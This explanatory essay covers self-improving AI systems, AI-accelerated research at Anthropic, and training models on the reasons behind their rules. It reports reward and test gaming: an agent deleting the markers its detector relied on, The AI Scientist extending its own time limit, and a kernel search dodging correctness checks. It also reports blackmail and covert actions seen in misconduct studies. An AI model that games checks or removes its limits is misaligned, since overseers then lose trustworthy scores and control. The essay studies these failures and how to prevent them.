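Most self-improving systems built so far keep the design that scores highest on a measure chosen by people. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works this way. A programmer gives it instructions, some starting code and an evaluator, a program that scores other programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve draws earlier programs from a database, has language models change them, and runs and scores the results. Only the top-ranked correct programs go back into the database, where they become starting points for further changes.

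AlphaEvolve normally works on programs for other people, while its own language models' weights, evaluator and search procedure stay the same. It becomes part of a self-improvement loop when one of those programs helps to build the next model. Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to make one of the calculations in training its Gemini models 23% faster, and reported that this cut their training time by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, this slightly sped up the making of its own successor. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, and a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method.

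Other developers can use the same approach. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

People using AlphaEvolve no longer write the winning program, but they have to write a score that rewards what they want, which can take longer than they expect. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not known they needed to state. The mathematician Terence Tao, who tried AlphaEvolve on a large number of problems, wrote in 2025 that it was extremely good at finding flaws in scoring code. One problem was to find a polygon in which each corner was the same distance from four others, and the scoring code ignored tiny differences to allow for rounding. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, so the distances between them were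 practically zero and counted as equal. Exact arithmetic prevents this, but somebody first had to examine the winning answer to find the flaw.

### Coding agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

Some coding agents do change themselves, though usually only in part. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent A as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the language model's weights and Σ is the scaffold, including its instructions, memory, tools and control code. Each new version comes from

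A_{t+1} = IMPROVE(A_0, …, A_t; S_t)

Here S_t is the information that guides the change, such as test results, records of past attempts or criticism. In these coding agents, θ stays fixed and only Σ changes. The purpose of a safety limit can therefore affect the next version only if S_t includes it, the model learned it in training, the existing scaffold contains it, or people apply it when they approve the change.

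The best-known system of this type is the Darwin Gödel Machine, or DGM. It is named after the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. A Gödel machine rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody found a feasible way to build one, and the DGM replaced the proof with tests. Testing avoids the difficulty with Löb's theorem but gives up any guarantee about the next version.

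The DGM keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round, it picks some as parents. Each parent edits its own code to produce a new agent, which then attempts programming tasks. A new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a weak design sometimes leads to a strong one. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports that over 80 rounds the best score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing faults in real software projects, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The model stayed the same throughout, so the gains came entirely from the scaffold. For instance, the agents gave themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and added a step that writes several solutions and chooses among them.

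The 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes two successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. If one agent solves 50% of the tasks but its descendants solve 47%, while another solves 45% and its descendants solve 55%, it would put more effort into the second agent. Live-SWE-agent starts with a simple scaffold and writes new tools for itself while it works on a task, without producing generations of agents.

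Other systems, such as Hyperagents (2026), can also edit the procedure they use to make changes. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* credits this with improvements across several fields.

| System | What changes | How it judges a change | What stays fixed | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | A program its user supplies | The user's evaluator | Model, evaluator, search procedure | 1% less training time for Gemini |
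| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's scaffold | Programming tasks | Model, tests, rules for the archive | From 20% to 50% on SWE-bench |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's scaffold | Programming tasks, including its descendants' results | Model, tests, rule for choosing parents | Matched the best human-designed agents on a smaller version of SWE-bench |
| Live-SWE-agent | Its tools, during a task | The agent decides what helps | Model | About 75% on a checked version of SWE-bench, some five points above its starting scaffold |
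| Hyperagents | The scaffold and the procedure for changing it | Tasks in several fields | Model | Gains in several fields |

In most of these systems, people choose the tests and a program then chooses the successors. The DGM could not change its rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents. Making those rules editable was left to later work, and Hyperagents has since made some progress towards that. Nothing outside Live-SWE-agent evaluates each new version of its tools before the agent adopts it, although its changes only have to last for one task.

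Judging an agent by its descendants may lead to better designs, but it resembles the population-based training that Krueger and his co-authors tested. If one agent weakens a check and its descendants inherit the change, the whole family scores higher, and the search will explore that family more.

Developers could also miss such changes because *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) points out that companies' safety frameworks schedule new assessments around training. A scaffold that changes between assessments can go unexamined, even though the DGM more than doubled its score by changing its scaffold, without any training. In the agents that *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* studies, the scaffold is ordinary source code, so a reviewer can at least read a change before the new version runs, which nobody can yet do with a change to a model's weights.

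### Deleting the check

In a separate experiment, the DGM's developers tried to fix a common fault in coding agents. A language model sometimes reports running a program's tests, and even makes up their output, when it hasn't run them. The developers had the scaffold put markers around genuine output so that a detector could spot invented output, and used the DGM to produce agents that invented less. Despite being instructed not to, one agent removed the code that added the markers, which left the detector with nothing to report and gave the agent a perfect score.

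The markers were there to show whether an agent had run its tests. The score included only the detector's result, so an agent that stopped inventing output and one that disabled the detector scored the same. The oracle in the previous section could likewise edit the settings file that held its limits. The instructions forbade removing the markers, but breaking them didn't lower the score. It isn't clear whether the model removed the markers to fool the detector, but the search would have favoured the change either way.

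An earlier system, The AI Scientist, was built by the company Sakana AI in 2024 to propose ideas in machine learning, run experiments and write papers about them. Its developers limited how long each experiment could run. When an experiment took too long, the system sometimes edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. The developers judged its papers with an automated reviewer, which assessed the research but didn't measure whether the time limit had served its purpose. Unlike removing the markers, extending the limit didn't directly raise a score, but it removed an obstacle to finishing a paper.

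In February 2025 Sakana AI announced another system, which searched for faster programs for graphics chips. The company soon acknowledged that the system had exploited the way the evaluation code used memory, and in some cases had avoided the check that its programs gave correct results. In this case the scoring was meant to fail incorrect programs, but the search found a bug in the test that checked for them.

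All three cases are small, and people caught them by reading code or repeating measurements. They show that real systems sometimes remove a limit when they can edit it and benefit from removing it. They don't show how often self-improving systems do this, because cases nobody noticed aren't in the record. Keeping the detector's markers in code the agents couldn't edit would have prevented the first case, and a similar barrier would have prevented the second. Preventing the third would have required a better test.

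### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

At AI companies, the successor is usually a new model with new weights, and AI systems do part of the research that produces it. Drexler had expected this kind of automation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for laws that set speed limits to prevent what he terms full recursive self-improvement. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei describes a spectrum. At one end, models write code for filtering data, as they have for years. At the other, a model builds its successor, which builds the next one, and no human intervenes or understands the process. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

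The most detailed outside evidence about where Anthropic is on this spectrum comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

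METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

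METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. He also points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to more complicated work.

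Readers can't check the estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the information could speed up other developers, is plausible, but the public has to trust METR's judgement about the most important evidence, including the evidence that AI was the cause. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

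In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra tried to work out what a doubling implies for individual researchers. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Models improve through both better methods and more training compute. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If progress doubles while compute grows at its old rate, better methods must supply three times as much as before (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). If methods used to supply two-thirds, they must supply two and a half times as much. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

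Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of the work, so two to three times the progress requires four to nine times the work. Cotra adjusts this for the easiest ideas running out first and estimates roughly ten times the work. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. This similar figure gives the estimate some support, although people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and a small change in Cotra's assumptions would change the result a lot.

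### Who chooses the next model

As far as the public evidence shows, people still make the main decisions about Anthropic's next model. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described early signs that it soon might. People are already less involved in smaller decisions. According to *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Anthropic reported that as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase, and that engineers increasingly set the goal and let the model choose the method.

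How much judgement people exercise therefore depends on how closely they check work they didn't do. A researcher who oversees ten times as much work in the same number of hours can give each piece only about a tenth of the attention. They can compensate by concentrating on the most important decisions, such as which changes go into a large training run. But AI systems increasingly plan, run and summarise the experiments behind those decisions, so a person can have the final say over a successor model and still depend on the present model for nearly everything they know about the successor.

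Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra explains, Anthropic meets it if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a private version of the report Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the overall factor was higher. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

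Such a threshold is meant to give early warning, and a measurement of 1.97 is no more reassuring than one of 2.03 when the uncertainty runs from 1.3 to 3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In early November Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it announced in an amended filing that it had. Anthropic based that conclusion on its overall pace and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

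On 30 November Amodei announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that this limit is an experiment and that Anthropic had also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei proposed that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend.

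Häggström, a mathematician, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that AI will pass beyond human control after six more generations of models, and calculates that the waits would delay this by at most 6 × 14 = 84 days. He says even this figure is generous, because it assumes that research stops during each wait. Anthropic can continue its research with older models. If a new model makes research 1.25 times as fast as the old one does, 14 days of research with the old model equal 11.2 days with the new one. Each wait then delays research by 2.8 days, or about 17 days over six generations.

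The 14-day wait hardly matters as a delay, but it could matter more as a chance for people to examine a model before it helps build its successor. That depends on what Anthropic tests during those days and whether a bad result would keep the model out of research. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants written into law would give outside evaluators a more realistic amount of time, particularly to find problems that appear only in long tasks.

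### Teaching a model the reasons for its rules

A limit on an AI system is more likely to carry over to its successor if the AI systems helping to build that successor understand the limit's purpose. Anthropic has adopted a version of this idea. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to construct the rules itself and to find the best action in cases the rules don't anticipate. The constitution also gives Anthropic's reasons for the few things Claude must never do. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to apply broad principles in new situations instead of mechanically following specific rules.

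The best published test of whether reasons help is Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). It studied fictional situations in which a model has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging a competing system's research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of trials, on average. The researchers then trained copies of it on different sets of examples.

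| Training examples | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None of these | 22% |
| The model behaves well in similar situations | 15% |
| The model behaves well and reasons openly about its ethics | About 3% |
| The same, with almost three times as much data | About 1% |
| The model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | About 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

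The model behaved well in both of the first two sets of examples. Examples with little explanation removed about a third of the misconduct, and examples with more ethical reasoning removed more than four-fifths. The result held when the sets were the same size. Three million tokens of the examples of advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the model's own good behaviour.

The advice result also matters for the comparison between tools and agents, because training on examples that contained only conversations improved what the model did when it could act. Training on answers can therefore change a model's conduct, even though its answers in one setting can be a poor guide to its conduct in another.

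The experiment compared good actions with good actions plus reasoning, not bare rules with rules plus reasons. The examples with more reasoning may also have been better in other ways. To produce them, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to let people make the final decisions, then removed those instructions before training. The final row of the table also suggests that advice alone isn't enough and that its content matters a great deal.

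In a September 2025 study, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained two OpenAI models to reason about a written policy against acting covertly. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of trials in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the researchers mainly compared the models before and after training, so this study can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the reasons either. The trained models also recognised tests more often, which probably explains some of the improvement. A direct comparison would give one group of models only a list of rules, give another the same rules with their purposes, and test both on cases the rules don't mention.

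None of these experiments had a model design its successor. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit its score when training rewards that. A search like the DGM's offers this kind of reward. Suppose that teaching reasons cut the share of proposed designs that disable a check from 5% to 0.5%. Over 80 proposals, the chance of getting at least one such design would fall from 98% to 33%. This is a large improvement, but if disabling the check raises the score and nobody notices, the search will still favour a design that does it. The reasons would need to affect which designs are selected as well as which are proposed.

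How long the lesson lasts also depends on which part of the system changes. If only the scaffold changes, as in the DGM, every version uses the same model, and whatever that model learned about the purpose of its limits is still in its weights. When a company trains a new model, it has to teach the lesson again, and AI systems now do some of the teaching. Claude wrote the examples of advice that Kutasov and colleagues used and did the final rewrite that made them so effective. In that case, people had written the constitution and chose between sets of examples by testing how the resulting models behaved.
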